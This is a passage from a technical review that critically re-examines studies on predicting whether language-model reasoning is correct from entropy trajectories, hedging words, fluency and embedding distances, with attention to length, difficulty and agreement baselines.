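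| Trace selected | R1-Distill-7B: AIME | BRUMO | HMMT | Minerva | Qwen3-8B: AIME | BRUMO | HMMT | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (average accuracy) | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Highest self-certainty | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Highest confidence | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Lowest entropy | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
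| Fewest spikes and falls | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Most spikes and falls | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Highest variance | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Lowest variance | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The abstract's gain of 10–32% on AIME is relative and applies to R1-Distill-7B. Choosing the trace with the fewest spikes gave an accuracy of 0.53, which is 32% higher than the 0.40 expected from choosing a trace at random and 10% higher than the 0.48 from self-certainty, an existing confidence score based on the model's token probabilities. The 0.05 difference from self-certainty amounts to one and a half questions out of 30. Over all eight columns, choosing the trace with the fewest spikes beat self-certainty by an average of about two percentage points. On MinervaMath, the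 largest set, it gained one point for one model and none for the other.

Averaging over seeds makes these figures only a little more reliable. For R1-Distill-7B on AIME, two of the three seeds gave the same accuracy under every selection rule.

The other two baselines are weak. With Qwen3-8B, picking the most confident trace did worse than picking one at random on all four question sets. The longer paper's appendix also compares picking the smoothest trace with taking a majority vote over three traces per AIME question. Picking the smoothest trace got two more questions right than voting with Qwen3-8B, four more with a Llama-based reasoning model, and the same number with R1-Distill-7B.

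The short paper by Gwak and colleagues tests only Qwen3-8B and adds CoT-decoding, which also selects by confidence, to the baselines. Selecting the trace with the highest variance gave higher accuracy than self-certainty on AIME (0.722 against 0.689) and MinervaMath (0.342 against 0.332), but lower accuracy on HMMT (0.456 against 0.467). The paper reports gains over self-certainty of 4.9 points on AIME and 1.6 on MinervaMath, but these are the gains over average accuracy. The gains over self-certainty are 3.3 and 1.0 points.

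### Length as an explanation for the gains

Comparing traces for the same question rules out difficulty as an explanation, but not trace length. Neither paper lists length as a baseline, though picking the shortest of the five traces would have been an obvious comparison.

Longer traces are likely to have more spikes. If a trace's changes followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% of them would be more than three standard deviations from the average, so a 400-step trace would have about one spike on average and a 100-step trace about a quarter as many. A trace with fewer than twelve steps can't have any. It has at most ten changes, and since none of n values can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their mean, none of those changes can exceed three.

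The examples in the longer paper fit this explanation. Gwak and colleagues describe the trace with the most spikes as redundant and confused, and the one with the fewest as simple and concise. They also note that some wrong traces were shorter than right ones, so length may not be the full explanation.

Global variance could depend on length too, because a longer trace is more likely to contain an extreme step, which lowers the variance after rescaling. It could also reflect how the trace ends. On AIME, the average entropy of correct traces fell almost to zero by the last steps, while the average for incorrect traces stayed flat and noisy. A trace whose entropy starts high and ends low has a high variance, so the entropy of the last few steps might predict correctness as well as global variance does.

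### How the results hold up under other settings

One robustness check replaces the blank-line steps with windows of 2,048 tokens. The longer paper presents the results as consistent with its local finding, but the traces with the most and the fewest spikes had identical accuracy in all nine combinations of model and competition. The twelve-step minimum probably explains this, because a trace would need more than 22,500 tokens to have any spikes. Most traces would therefore tie at zero, and choosing the most or the fewest spikes would select the same trace. The check provides almost no evidence about local evenness, but it supports the global finding, since the trace with the higher variance was correct more often in eight of the nine combinations.

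Splitting traces at words such as "But" and "Wait" reversed the pattern. With this split, local evenness helped in seven of nine combinations, but high variance helped in only four, hurt in three and made no difference in two. Qwen3-8B on HMMT was an exception when the threshold for a spike varied from two to five standard deviations. The trace with fewer spikes was less accurate by 0.10 to 0.17 at every threshold, although it was more accurate in the main results.

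In another experiment, Gwak and colleagues changed the evenness of the traces by asking the models to solve AIME problems as if explaining them to a listener. Global variance rose by about 6% for Qwen3-8B and 11% for R1-Distill-7B, and the local measure of spikes and falls dropped by about 29% and 18%. Both changes are in the direction associated with correct answers, but accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.41 to 0.37 for R1-Distill-7B. These drops are small given that there were only 30 questions, and the prompt may have changed other things as well. Still, the result suggests that evenness doesn't itself make answers right, and that its relationship with correctness may not carry over from one prompt to another.

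### A reported reversal between training methods

Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) claim in a preprint, *The Density of Thought*, that the direction of the signal depends on how a model was trained. They tested six models on 60 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Four were Qwen2.5 models with standard supervised fine-tuning, and two were DeepSeek models distilled from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

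Their measure is a global one. They calculate the average negative log-probability per token in each step, rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, and take the variance. They then define a gap:

gap = mean variance of correct traces − mean variance of wrong traces.

A positive gap therefore means that correct traces are less even. The paper interprets the results differently.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Correct traces, by the definition | Correct traces, as the paper interprets them |
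|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.7% | −0.029 | More even | Less even |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.7% | +0.020 | Less even | More even |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.0% | −0.003 | About the same | About the same |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | −0.001 | About the same | About the same |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.7% | +0.013 | Less even | Less even |
| R1-Distill-7B | 76.7% | +0.014 | Less even | Less even |

The comparison behind the claimed reversal, between Qwen2.5-1.5B and the two distilled models, shows no reversal between training methods because all three gaps are positive. Correct traces are less even in all three models if the definition is correct, or more even in all three if the subtraction was actually done the other way round. The only sizeable gap with the opposite sign is for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had the same kind of training as Qwen2.5-1.5B.

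The gaps are also uncertain. A later table in the same paper gives +0.002 instead of +0.020 for what appears to be the same run of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The gap for R1-Distill-7B is based on 46 correct traces and only 14 wrong ones, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for any of the six gaps. It also doesn't control for length or average log-probability.

If the definition is right, the results for the distilled models match the global finding of Gwak and colleagues, who tested one of the same models. Kalhan and colleagues instead cite the 10–32% gain as evidence that evenness helps, but that gain came from the local measure, which they didn't test.

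### Entropy that never rises

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, preprint, March 2026) reports the most carefully controlled test of a smoothness signature among these studies. The test measures uncertainty about the final answer instead of the next token.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first writes one solution. The program then makes the model continue from the end of each step five times and extracts a number from each continuation as its answer. Hₖ is the entropy of the five answers after step k, with each distinct answer's share of the five as its probability. A solution is monotone if Hₖ never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

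Suppose the five continuations after the first step give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, so the entropy is 0.95 nats. If four of the five give 12 after the second step and all five do after the third, the entropy falls to 0.50 and then to 0, so the solution is monotone. If the second step had instead led to 12, 12, 15, 15 and 20, the entropy would have risen to 1.05, and the solution would not be monotone.

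On 300 GSM8K problems, 221 solutions were monotone. Of these, 68.8% were correct, compared with 46.8% of the other 79, so the odds of being correct were 2.5 times as high for monotone solutions. The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last had a correlation of only −0.06 with correctness. Zhao concludes that the shape of the trajectory matters, rather than the size of the drop.

Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. A solution counts as monotone even if its entropy stays flat. When a question is so easy that all five continuations agree from the start, the entropy is zero throughout, so the solution is monotone but has no drop. Easy questions therefore raise the accuracy of monotone solutions and weaken any link between a large drop and correctness. It is unclear how many of the 221 solutions had zero entropy throughout.

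One of Zhao's robustness checks could hardly have failed. Zhao varied the tolerance for a rise in entropy from 0 to 0.10 nats and found exactly the same result each time. When all five continuations give an answer, the entropy can take only seven values, and the smallest possible rise between two of them is 0.105 nats, so no tolerance up to 0.10 can change which solutions count as monotone.

### What monotonicity adds to length and agreement

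Longer solutions have more chances for entropy to rise. Of the solutions with three steps or fewer, 81.2% were monotone, compared with 64.7% of those with six or more. Controlling for the number of steps lowered the correlation between monotonicity and correctness only slightly, from 0.200 to 0.179 (p = 0.0018).

The entropy at early steps may partly reflect how many tokens a solution needed, as distinct from how many steps it had. The average solution had 235 tokens and about five steps, so a continuation from the end of the first step needed roughly 190 more tokens, but Zhao capped continuations at 150. Many early continuations may therefore have stopped before reaching an answer, in which case the program would have read whatever number came last.

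A logistic regression accounts for question difficulty by predicting correctness from monotonicity together with the number of steps, the length of the question and the agreement among three separately sampled solutions. The odds ratio for monotonicity was 2.37 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 3.98). Among problems with the same level of agreement, the gap in accuracy between monotone and other solutions was 21.5 percentage points, compared with 21.9 originally.

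This is good evidence that monotonicity helped predict correctness on these problems beyond what three-sample agreement could. Three-sample agreement is a noisy control, but noise alone probably can't explain the result. If the control captured only half of the relevant variation, a perfect one would reduce the gap by about twice as much, and that reduction would still be less than one percentage point.

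A second regression used monotonicity, the number of steps and the entropy after the last step, and reached an AUROC of 0.627. Monotonicity alone reached 0.591. The preprint doesn't give the AUROC of the other two predictors without monotonicity, so we can't calculate exactly how much monotonicity added. Their correlations with correctness, 0.101 and 0.093, correspond to AUROCs of about 0.56 and 0.55. Together they probably scored below 0.6, so monotonicity probably added a few hundredths to the AUROC.

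Neither regression includes semantic entropy or token log-probability, although the program recorded token log-probability. The first step's mean log-probability had a correlation of 0.166 with correctness, higher than the correlations for the number of steps and the final entropy. Monotonicity uses about 25 continuations per problem, so a fairer test would compare it with other summaries of the same continuations, such as their average entropy over all steps.

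### Larger runs and other seeds

Zhao repeated the comparison on the full GSM8K test set and MATH-500, and with another model. The last two columns for the full test set and MATH-500, and the AUROC for Mistral-7B, were calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Run | Problems | Accuracy | Monotone: right | Others: right | Odds ratio | AUROC of monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
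| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K pilot | 300 | 63.0% | 68.8% | 46.8% | 2.5 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full GSM8K | 1,319 | 89.5% | 93.2% | 81.7% | 3.1 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 500 | 39.4% | 63.7% | 30.4% | 4.0 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 300 | 51.3% | 72.3% | 37.6% | 4.3 | 0.67 |

The association appears in every run. Three further runs of 300 problems with other random seeds had smaller gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 percentage points, averaging 9.1, so 21.9 points is not typical. The smaller gaps are not a sign of a weaker association, because accuracy was higher in those runs, which leaves less room for a gap, and the average odds ratio was 3.24.

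The pilot's low accuracy is more worrying. If the model gets 89.5% of GSM8K problems right, its accuracy on a random 300 should usually be between 86% and 93%, not 63%. Something other than the choice of problems must have differed between the runs, such as the prompt, the output limit or the grading. Zhao notes that using raw text prompts instead of the model's chat format lowers accuracy to about 38%. If a fault caused many of the pilot's errors, monotonicity may have predicted correctness partly by detecting that fault. Both regressions and the comparisons with other measures use only the pilot, so the best evidence that monotonicity adds predictive value beyond the other measures comes from the least typical run.

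On MATH-500, the number of times entropy rose predicted correctness better than whether it rose at all. Solutions with no rises were right 63.7% of the time, those with one rise 43.4%, those with two 24.2%, and those with three or more 9.7%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.72. But the number of rises tends to grow with the number of steps, and the analysis didn't control for length. In Althoubi's study, length alone had an AUROC of at least 0.838 on the same problems, though with different models.

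### Comparison with cheaper measures

In the pilot, answering only the 221 problems with monotone solutions raised accuracy from 63.0% to 68.8%. Answering the 221 problems with the fewest steps gave 65.6%, and choosing the same number by final entropy gave 65.2%. However, this comparison favors monotonicity because 221 is the number of monotone solutions. Over the whole range of coverage, the average error was almost the same for all three measures. The area under the curve of risk against coverage, where lower is better, was 0.311 for monotonicity, 0.310 for the number of steps and 0.313 for final entropy.

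Agreement did slightly better than monotonicity at the same coverage. When each answer was chosen by a vote among three solutions, 70.6% of the answers were right on the 221 problems with the most agreement. With five solutions, 69.7% were right. Three-sample agreement got only about four more answers right than monotonicity, which could easily be chance, but it used 831 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,500 for monotonicity.

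The comparison mixes two effects, because voting improves the answers as well as helping to select among them. With no selection, the three-sample vote was right 66.0% of the time, so selecting by agreement added 4.6 points, while selecting by monotonicity added 5.8. Monotonicity may therefore be at least as good at identifying doubtful answers, but a user who wants the most accurate answers would still do better with the vote. The regression results suggest that combining the two might work better than either alone, but the preprint doesn't report the combination's accuracy.

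The figure of 1,500 tokens is partly an estimate. It implies that continuations average about 52 tokens, which seems low, because the average continuation has about 40% of a 235-token solution left to write, or about 94 tokens.

### Learned trajectories and training on the signature

Monotonicity reduces a whole trajectory to a yes or a no. Zhao describes two methods that keep more information about the trajectory. *Temporalizing Confidence* (2025) checks how confidence changes over a trace against formal rules, some of which resemble monotonicity. *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (2026) combines the confidence of successive steps and accounts for how the steps depend on one another. The preprint doesn't compare monotonicity with either method.

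A learned predictor could find patterns that no one thought to define, but a good score wouldn't show that the shape of the trajectory matters, because the predictor also receives the trajectory's average, its final value and, usually, its length. An ablation would have to compare it with an equally flexible predictor that receives only those three values. Shuffling the steps within each trace would be another useful test. It keeps the average and the length the same, so any predictive power that disappears must have depended on the order.

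Training a model to produce smooth trajectories could make the signature useless. In the GSM8K pilot, 80% of correct solutions and 62% of wrong ones were monotone, so monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.59. If training rewarded falling entropy until 95% of both were monotone, the AUROC would drop to 0.5, even if accuracy stayed the same. A reward that also depended on correctness might preserve or increase the difference. Zhao leaves models trained to be monotone regardless of correctness to future work. Until someone tests this, a signature validated on one model needs to be validated again after any training that targets entropy.

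Forcing smoothness while the model is writing can do more damage. When Kalhan and colleagues inserted a corrective phrase each time the variance moved away from a target, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 8.3%. They conclude that the natural pattern of density is essential to the model's reasoning. But any unexpected phrase in the middle of a calculation could disrupt the model, regardless of its effect on the variance, so a fair control would insert unrelated phrases equally often.

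### Rhythm in the strict sense

Smoothness refers to how large the changes are, and rhythm to whether they repeat. A program could measure rhythm in the text, for example through variation in sentence length, or in the token probabilities. None of the four papers tests rhythm in either form, so they provide no evidence that it adds information to the baseline set.

A spectrum, the usual way to measure repetition in a series of numbers, divides the variance of the series among cycles of different lengths. If the entropies of eight steps alternate between 0.2 and 0.6, all of the variance belongs to a cycle of two steps. If the four low values come before the four high ones, the mean is still 0.4 and the variance still 0.04, but about 85% of the variance belongs to a cycle of eight steps. A spectrum can therefore distinguish traces with the same mean and variance, so it could add information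 to those two measures.

Length and format could both produce a misleading result. A short trace can't contain a long cycle, so the spectrum depends on length. A trace that alternates between a line of algebra and a sentence of explanation will have a strong cycle whether or not the algebra is right. If a model formats its answers to easy questions more regularly, rhythm will predict correctness even if it gives no information about the individual attempt.

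*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* found no consistent relationship between repeated phrases and correctness. Repeated phrases are the closest feature to rhythm that researchers have tested with strong controls. A test of rhythm could use the same controls for question and length, and also control for log-probability and agreement.

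## Evidence on fluency, hedging words and text embeddings

A program can also look for signs of error in the wording of an answer by measuring how fluent the text is, counting the words that express doubt, or comparing the reasoning with a list of possible answers. A user can compute most of these features from the text alone, even when the model's provider doesn't release token probabilities.

### Fluency

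The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, and its meaning depends on which model supplies the probabilities. If they come from the model that wrote the answer, perplexity is mean log-probability in another form, so it is not a new fluency signature and adds no information to a baseline set that includes mean log-probability.

Perplexity under a second model can add information, because the first model's probabilities don't determine it. But that information may have little to do with fluency. Suppose a second model scores "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra", with one token per word. The first five words have a total log-probability of −1.5 in both sentences. "Sydney" gets −3.0 and "Canberra" −0.1, so the mean log-probabilities are −0.75 and −0.27. The sentences are equally fluent, and the whole difference comes from what the second model has learned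 about Australia. A fair test would include the second model's own answer in the baseline set, or score only the words around the answer.

Human ratings of fluency have a similar weakness, because a reader who notices that an answer is wrong may also rate its prose lower. This would make fluency look like a better predictor than it is. Raters who see the text without its names and numbers would be less likely to let errors affect their ratings.

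Repetition and vocabulary variety are cruder measures of fluency that don't require a second model. In the regressions from *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* described earlier, both were related to correctness mainly on Cortes, a set of relational reasoning problems. The rate of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong Cortes traces than in correct ones, and the share of distinct words was 4.1 points lower. These results remain significant after correction for the study's eight tests, but they are based on at most 48 wrong traces, because each of the six models made only five to eight errors on Cortes.

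Length may also explain part of the Cortes results. The share of distinct words falls as a text gets longer, and the regression treats this fall as proportional to the logarithm of length. Wrong traces on Cortes tended to be longer, so if the fall isn't proportional, some of the effect of length would look like a difference in wording.

### Hedging in ordinary answers

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined how often models hedge without being asked to express confidence. They hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The odds of hedging were 2.45 times as high for wrong answers, but hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, because three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

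The published percentages imply that about 44% of the answers were wrong and about 17% contained a hedge. Rejecting every hedged answer would therefore raise accuracy from about 56% to about 60% among the remaining answers. This calculation does not compare the gain with a baseline.

The models also often gave no hedge when they had to guess. Some prompts left out what or whom the question was about, and 52.0% of the models' answers to these prompts were wrong. The models hedged in only 27.3% of those wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete prompts, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Only 27 of 471 answers to the incomplete prompts stated an assumption or noted that something was missing before answering.

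### Hedging in reasoning traces

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found a higher density of tentative words, such as "might" and "could", in wrong mathematical explanations than in right ones (p < 0.001). The paper calls low tentativeness a reliable proxy for accuracy. The p-value is evidence that the averages differ, but it doesn't measure how well the density of tentative words distinguishes individual right answers from wrong ones.

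Hedge density doesn't remove the effect of length either, because density can itself rise with length and predict correctness for that reason alone. For example, if a trace of 1,000 words has 5 hedges and one of 10,000 words has 100, the density doubles from 5 to 10 per thousand words. In Althoubi's data for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, dividing the hedge count by length lowered its AUROC on MATH-500 from 0.815 to 0.611, and residualising the count on length lowered it from 0.807 to 0.474. (The preprint gives both 0.815 and 0.807 for the raw count.) Length probably accounts for most of what the density predicted.

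The same correction moved the AUROC for Gemma-3-12B from 0.467 to 0.148, which becomes 0.852 with the direction reversed. This is more likely because many of the model's answers contain no hedges at all than because more hedging at a given length is a strong sign of a right answer. Suppose a right answer of 500 tokens and a wrong one of 900 both have no hedges, and the fitted line predicts one hedge per 1,000 tokens. The right answer then has 0.5 fewer hedges than predicted and the wrong one has 0.9 fewer, so the wrong answer looks less hesitant for its length.

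Among answers without hedges, the corrected score just ranks answers by length in reverse. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, so reversing it gives 0.107, close to the observed 0.148. Using ranks, as Althoubi did, doesn't prevent this problem, because all answers without hedges share one rank.

Althoubi's six-input predictor is a better test of whether hedging adds information, because it also includes length and agreement. The weight on hedging was between −0.03 and +0.04 for seven of the eight models, including +0.007 for Gemma-3-12B. For the eighth, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, it was +0.160, meaning that fewer hedges raised the predicted chance of a right answer. The weights on agreement ranged from 0.83 to 1.97. None of these weights has a confidence interval, so hedging could still make a small contribution.

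### Why two length-controlled studies differ

On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* did find a difference after controlling for length. As reported earlier, wrong traces had 0.435 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. This estimate has a standard error of 0.128, so its t-statistic is 3.4. The data include 1,637 attempts at 400 puzzles by six models, which leaves about 1,230 degrees of freedom after the controls. The partial correlation is then roughly

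3.4 / √(3.4² + 1,230) = 0.10.

The regression predicts hedging from correctness, but the partial correlation is the same in either direction. Hedging therefore accounts for about 1% of the variance in correctness that the controls leave unexplained. The figure is approximate because the published standard error is adjusted for repeated attempts at the same puzzle. An effect of this size is compatible with Althoubi's near-zero weights.

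The studies also make different comparisons. Althoubi pools answers to different problems and doesn't control for difficulty, so the AUROC mostly measures whether hedging identifies the problems a model gets wrong. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* compares different models' attempts at the same puzzle. Hedging could add no information beyond length about which problems are hard, but still differ slightly between right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

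The tasks also differ widely. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on got 96% of its MATH-500 answers right, while the models on H-ARC failed 85% of their attempts (1,390 of 1,637). Researchers could find out which difference matters by running both analyses on repeated attempts by one model at the same problems.

### What hedging words measure

Words such as "wait" and "but" may not express doubt about the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each trace where the model settled on its answer, then measured how often sentences before and after that point began with such words. In three models on mathematics and science questions, "wait" and "but" were among the most common markers both before and after that point. A hedge count therefore includes many words written after the model had settled on its answer.

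*SELFDOUBT* tries to make the hedge count more informative by dividing it by the number of expressions that signal checking. Because models express doubt differently, it adapts its word lists to each model. Several language models first propose words, five times each, and a program repeatedly discards the words least similar in meaning to the rest. The method then expands the lists for each model using that model's unlabelled traces.

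The ratio of hedges to checks doesn't depend on trace length if both grow at the same rate. A trace with 12 hedges and 6 checks has a ratio of 2, as does a trace twice as long with 24 hedges and 12 checks. But if a model that is stuck keeps hedging and checks less often, the ratio still rises with length, so length needs to stay in the baseline set.

A judge model can also rate how decisive a text sounds, taking into account more than single words. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash for this in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, and its ratings of short texts correlated with human ratings at 0.884. They studied whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence, not whether that wording predicts correctness, but their averages give a rough indication of that. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answered 76.2% of legal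 questions correctly, with an average decisiveness of 0.666, and 6.3% of very hard expert questions, with an average of 0.680. Average decisiveness didn't distinguish the easier set from the harder one, though decisiveness might still distinguish right from wrong answers within each set.

Gani and colleagues also compared decisiveness with three estimates of internal confidence, based on hidden states, token probabilities and repeated sampling. The estimates often disagreed about the same traces. Whether wording adds information beyond internal confidence therefore depends on which of these estimates the baseline includes.

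### Distance between reasoning and candidate answers

An embedding model turns text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The preprint *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) used one to measure how close a model's reasoning comes to each possible answer. The embedding model processes only the output, so the method doesn't need the hidden states of the model that wrote it. The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and later ones added Llama 3.3 70B.

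The model answers a multiple-choice question four times without seeing the options. A program cuts each reasoning trace into overlapping windows of 30 words and embeds the second-to-last window and the text of each option. It then calculates the cosine distance between the window and each option, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages it over the four traces. The method picks the option with the smallest average distance D and gives that pick a score:

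geometry score = exp(β × D of the pick) / Σ exp(β × D of each option).

The researchers fit the slope β on training questions. It is negative, so an option scores higher when it is nearer than the others. With β = −25, about the value for Gemini on MedQA's medical exam questions, distances of 0.30, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40 give the nearest option a score of 0.69. If the other three distances were 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, its score would be 0.35.

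The method skips the last window because it often restates the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the slope for that window was positive for both models, so the correct option tended to be farther from it than the others. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues attribute this to the last window being closest to whichever option the model is about to choose. That doesn't fit their figures, because the option closest to the last window was right only 21% or 22% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 65% and 51% of the time. The positive slope is therefore unexplained, and the choice of window could matter on new question sets too.

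### What the ablation compares

To test whether geometry adds information, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues combined it with four other features in a logistic regression and then removed it.

| Questions and model | Geometry alone | Best other feature | Other four combined | All five | Loss without geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Gemini | 0.821 | 0.562 | 0.577 | 0.826 | 0.249 |
| MedQA, Claude | 0.753 | 0.549 | 0.519 | 0.752 | 0.234 |
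| GPQA, Gemini | 0.710 | 0.593 | 0.560 | 0.701 | 0.141 |
| GPQA, Claude | 0.750 | 0.628 | 0.605 | 0.727 | 0.122 |

Removing geometry lowered the AUROC by 0.12 to 0.25, but the remaining features were close to chance, so the ablation doesn't show that geometry adds to a good baseline set. The four features are exact agreement among the short answers, their similarity in meaning, the average distance between successive windows, and whether Gemini and Claude most often gave the same answer. The distance between windows, which measures smoothness, scored only 0.490 to 0.593.

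One reason for the low scores is that the agreement feature compares raw strings, so two wordings of the same answer count as a disagreement. When the researchers matched each sampled answer to an option, four-sample agreement on GPQA reached 0.690 for Gemini and 0.747 for Claude, compared with 0.701 and 0.727 for the five features together. The geometric features kept more of their advantage on 273 MedQA questions, where the combination scored 0.827 for Gemini and 0.759 for Claude, compared with 0.643 and 0.712 for ten-sample agreement.

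The correctness label also biases the comparison towards the geometry score, because it records whether the option picked by the geometric method is right, and that option may not be the model's answer. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, and its agreement is high on 60 of those 80 and on 5 of the other 20. Agreement then predicts whether the model's own answers are right with an AUROC of 0.75. If the geometric pick matches the model's answer on 70% of the questions, regardless of agreement, and is wrong on the rest, the AUROC falls to 0.61, although agreement is as informative about the model's own answers as before. The geometry score avoids this problem because a narrow gap between the two nearest options is a sign that the method may have matched the reasoning to the wrong one.

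The GPQA results for Gemini also cover only 117 of the 198 questions. The researchers kept a question only if they could extract a short answer from all four traces, and the remaining questions may be easier to score.

### Keeping the answer fixed

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also ran a control that removes the problem with the label. They took the answer that won the vote among a model's traces and compared how well its vote share and its geometric margin over the other candidates predicted whether it was right. The geometric margin's AUROC was higher by a median of 0.060 across 18 settings. Voting and geometry picked the same answer on 94% of the questions, so choosing different answers can't explain much of the advantage.

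However, the control compares geometry with agreement without testing the two combined. Agreement among five traces takes few values, so many pairs of answers tie, and a continuous score can gain by ordering those pairs. If 30% of the pairs tied and geometry ordered 70% of them correctly, it would gain 0.30 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.06. That gain would reflect real information, though extra samples might provide some of it. In the tests by Del and colleagues, going from five samples to eight added between 0.02 and 0.03.

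An appendix reports a more direct test of what embeddings add to votes. It compares the vote margin between the top two options with a predictor that uses both embeddings and votes, on about 200 questions from each set.

| Questions | Vote margin | Votes and embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| MedQA | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The differences are not statistically significant. The gain may be smaller than in the fixed-answer control partly because the vote margin is a better baseline than the vote share. For example, splits of 3–2 and 3–1–1 both give the winner a share of 0.6, but the margins are 0.2 and 0.4. The two tests also use different candidate texts, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

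Geometry looks more useful for errors that agreement can't detect. The same appendix compares right answers with errors on questions where none of the traces proposed the correct option. Over six combinations of model and question set, the average AUROC was 0.54 for vote share, 0.70 for geometry and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. Geometry may therefore add information beyond agreement on such questions, but asking the model for its confidence works almost as well.

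### Adding geometry and stated confidence to other predictors

Users often have no list of options, so Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also tested a version in which another model proposes candidate answers. They divided the features into three groups. "Coverage" is based on how often the proposed candidates include the correct answer, according to a judge model. "Geometry" contains two embedding measures and two measures of agreement among five traces. The third group contains the model's stated confidence. The 18 settings combine three question sets, three answering models and two proposing models, and each setting has about 200 questions.

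The average gains below come from the published AUROCs. The last column gives the results of likelihood-ratio tests.

| Features | Median AUROC alone | Average gain when added to the other two sets | Settings with a significant addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.72 | 0.093 | 18 of 18 |
| Geometry, including agreement | 0.66 | 0.033 | 16 of 18 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.003 | 6 of 18 |

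The set labelled "geometry" includes agreement, so the result of 16 out of 18 doesn't establish that geometry adds to agreement. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues report that most of the set's predictive power comes from the embedding margin, which is some evidence that the votes aren't responsible. The 18 settings are also not independent, because each combination of question set and answering model appears twice.

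Coverage adds the most, but a user can't compute it as the preprint describes, because the judge needs the correct answer. This also undermines the main claim, that all three sets with four samples beat eight-sample agreement by a median of 0.075, since agreement is computed without the correct answer. Without Coverage, the median AUROC over the 18 settings drops from 0.78 to 0.69.

Coverage is a useful control for testing geometry because it estimates difficulty by how often another model finds the correct answer. The geometry set still added 0.033 to Coverage and stated confidence combined. The control is imperfect because the judge used for Coverage also supplies the correctness labels. When the researchers replaced the judge on MedQA, Coverage had an AUROC of 0.843 with the new judge's labels but 0.731 with the old judge's.

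Stated confidence added little on average, but with 200 questions, another predictor must improve the fit by about 0.01 nats per answer to be significant, so the likelihood-ratio test can easily miss a small gain. The value of stated confidence also varied by model and question set. In multiple-choice tests, Gemini's stated confidence on MedQA had an AUROC of 0.751 alone but added only 0.002 to geometry, while Claude's on MMLU-Pro had a similar AUROC of 0.738 and added 0.112. Del and colleagues found a large benefit from combining stated confidence with two-sample agreement, but they started from a much weaker baseline, so the two results are compatible.

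### Length, difficulty and vocabulary

Trace length probably doesn't explain the geometry results. The score uses a fixed-size window, and residualising on trace length changed its AUROC by at most 0.008.

The separate control for difficulty is less reassuring. When Boubnovski Martell and colleagues controlled for difficulty, estimated without the model under test, the AUROC of the three sets together fell from 0.65–0.92 to 0.50–0.72. They conclude that difficulty doesn't explain the whole signal. But an AUROC of 0.50 is chance, so no measurable signal remained in at least one setting, and we can't tell from the combined results how much of the signal from geometry remained.

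The signal comes partly from shared vocabulary, through meanings or technical terms that the embedding model recognises. In one test on MedQA, the researchers replaced the content words with arbitrary codes that changed from question to question. The AUROC of geometry fell from 0.848 to 0.673 for Gemini and from 0.760 to 0.666 for Claude. Switching to a different embedding model also reduced the median gain of the three sets over eight-sample agreement, from 0.075 to 0.035.

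Results were also weaker for Llama 3.3 70B, a less capable model. Geometry had an AUROC of 0.757 on MedQA and 0.626 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.541 (95% interval 0.458 to 0.620) on GPQA-Diamond, where the model answered just a third of the questions correctly.

### The missing baselines

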